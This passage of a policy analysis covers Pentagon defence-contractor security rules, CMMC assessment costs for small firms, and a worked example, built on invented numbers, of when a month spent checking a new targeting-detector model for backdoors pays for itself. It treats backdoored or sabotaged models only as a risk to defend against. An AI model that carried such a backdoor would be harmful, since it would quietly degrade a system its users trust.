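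National Law Review (2026) reports that the Senate committee's June bill offered companies grants of up to $100,000 towards the direct costs of an outside CMMC assessment, which the Pentagon estimates at $105,000. Fuentes and colleagues thought that lawmakers might drop the grants after the suspension. Losing them would be a pity if Phase II comes back, because grants reduce the burden on small firms while keeping the assessment.

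### What a month of checking costs

Officials who want to buy faster have a reasonable argument that delay puts the armed forces at a disadvantage. If vendors release a better version of a model every three months and approval takes three months, the armed forces will always be one version behind, while an enemy with fewer rules may not be. The old version may also have flaws that the new one corrects, so delay can be a security risk.

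A simple example with invented numbers can help compare the harm from delaying a model to check it with the harm from sabotage. Suppose an intelligence unit has a detector that finds 90 of every 100 missile launchers, and a new version finds 95. If the unit spends a month checking the new version for backdoors, it misses 5 more launchers in every 100 during that month than if it had switched immediately.

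Now suppose the new version has a backdoor that cuts the number of launchers it finds to 76 in every 100, and that it would stay in service for two years. If the check catches the backdoor, the unit keeps its old detector and finds 14 more launchers in every 100 for 24 months. The gain is 14 × 24, or 336, compared with a loss of 5 from the month's delay, in the same units. If the check catches 70% of backdoors, its average gain when there is a backdoor is about 235.

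The check is therefore worth a month's delay if the chance of a backdoor is above about 2% (5 divided by 235). If the unit can do the same check in a week, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the true chance, but it may well be below both thresholds. On these numbers, an official who refuses to wait a month for every update is not reckless.

The example leaves out two reasons to check a model. An enemy would hide its most important launchers, and a month's delay does little harm in peacetime. False alarms are a reason against checking, because each one delays a sound model further.

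The calculation also shows why a single rule for every system would be wasteful. The first version of a model from an unfamiliar supplier should get a long check. A small update from a known supplier might get a short check before use and a longer one afterwards, as long as the unit can go back to the old version. This would avoid most of the delay, but it wouldn't suit a drone that selects its own targets.

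Nobody can recall weights that a foreign intelligence service has copied, whereas a unit can withdraw a sabotaged model. This is the best argument for strict security before deployment, especially for the very capable models in the top tier of Section 1513. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues more generally that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) adds that much of the information adversaries want is outside government networks, with contractors.

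### Small firms

Security rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. Fuentes and colleagues cite estimates that a small business spends $148,200 in its first year on meeting the 110 requirements, and a larger one $543,400. The first amount is nearly 15% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million, while the second is about 0.05% for a company that takes in $1 billion.

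If a security rule drives the small companies out, the Pentagon has to buy from fewer and larger suppliers, which makes it more likely that many systems share the same flaw. When Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, announced the CMMC suspension, he said it would remove "paralyzing costs" and keep competition growing in the defence supply chain, according to the Department of War.

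Exempting companies from security rules for being small is a poor policy because attackers look for the easiest way in. The protection a company needs depends more on what it handles than on its size. A ten-person firm that labels classified footage needs much stronger protection than a large supplier of office chairs.

The Pentagon could also spare small firms much of the cost by giving them a secure place to work. Section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 act orders a task force to develop AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where people can train and test models. If the labelling firm's staff marked up the drone's images inside such an environment, the footage would never reach the firm's own computers, and the firm would have far less to secure. The environment could record who drew or deleted each box, which would help investigators trace a dishonest labeller. But the Pentagon would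 have to pay for the environment and find the accelerators to run it, and it says it is short of them.
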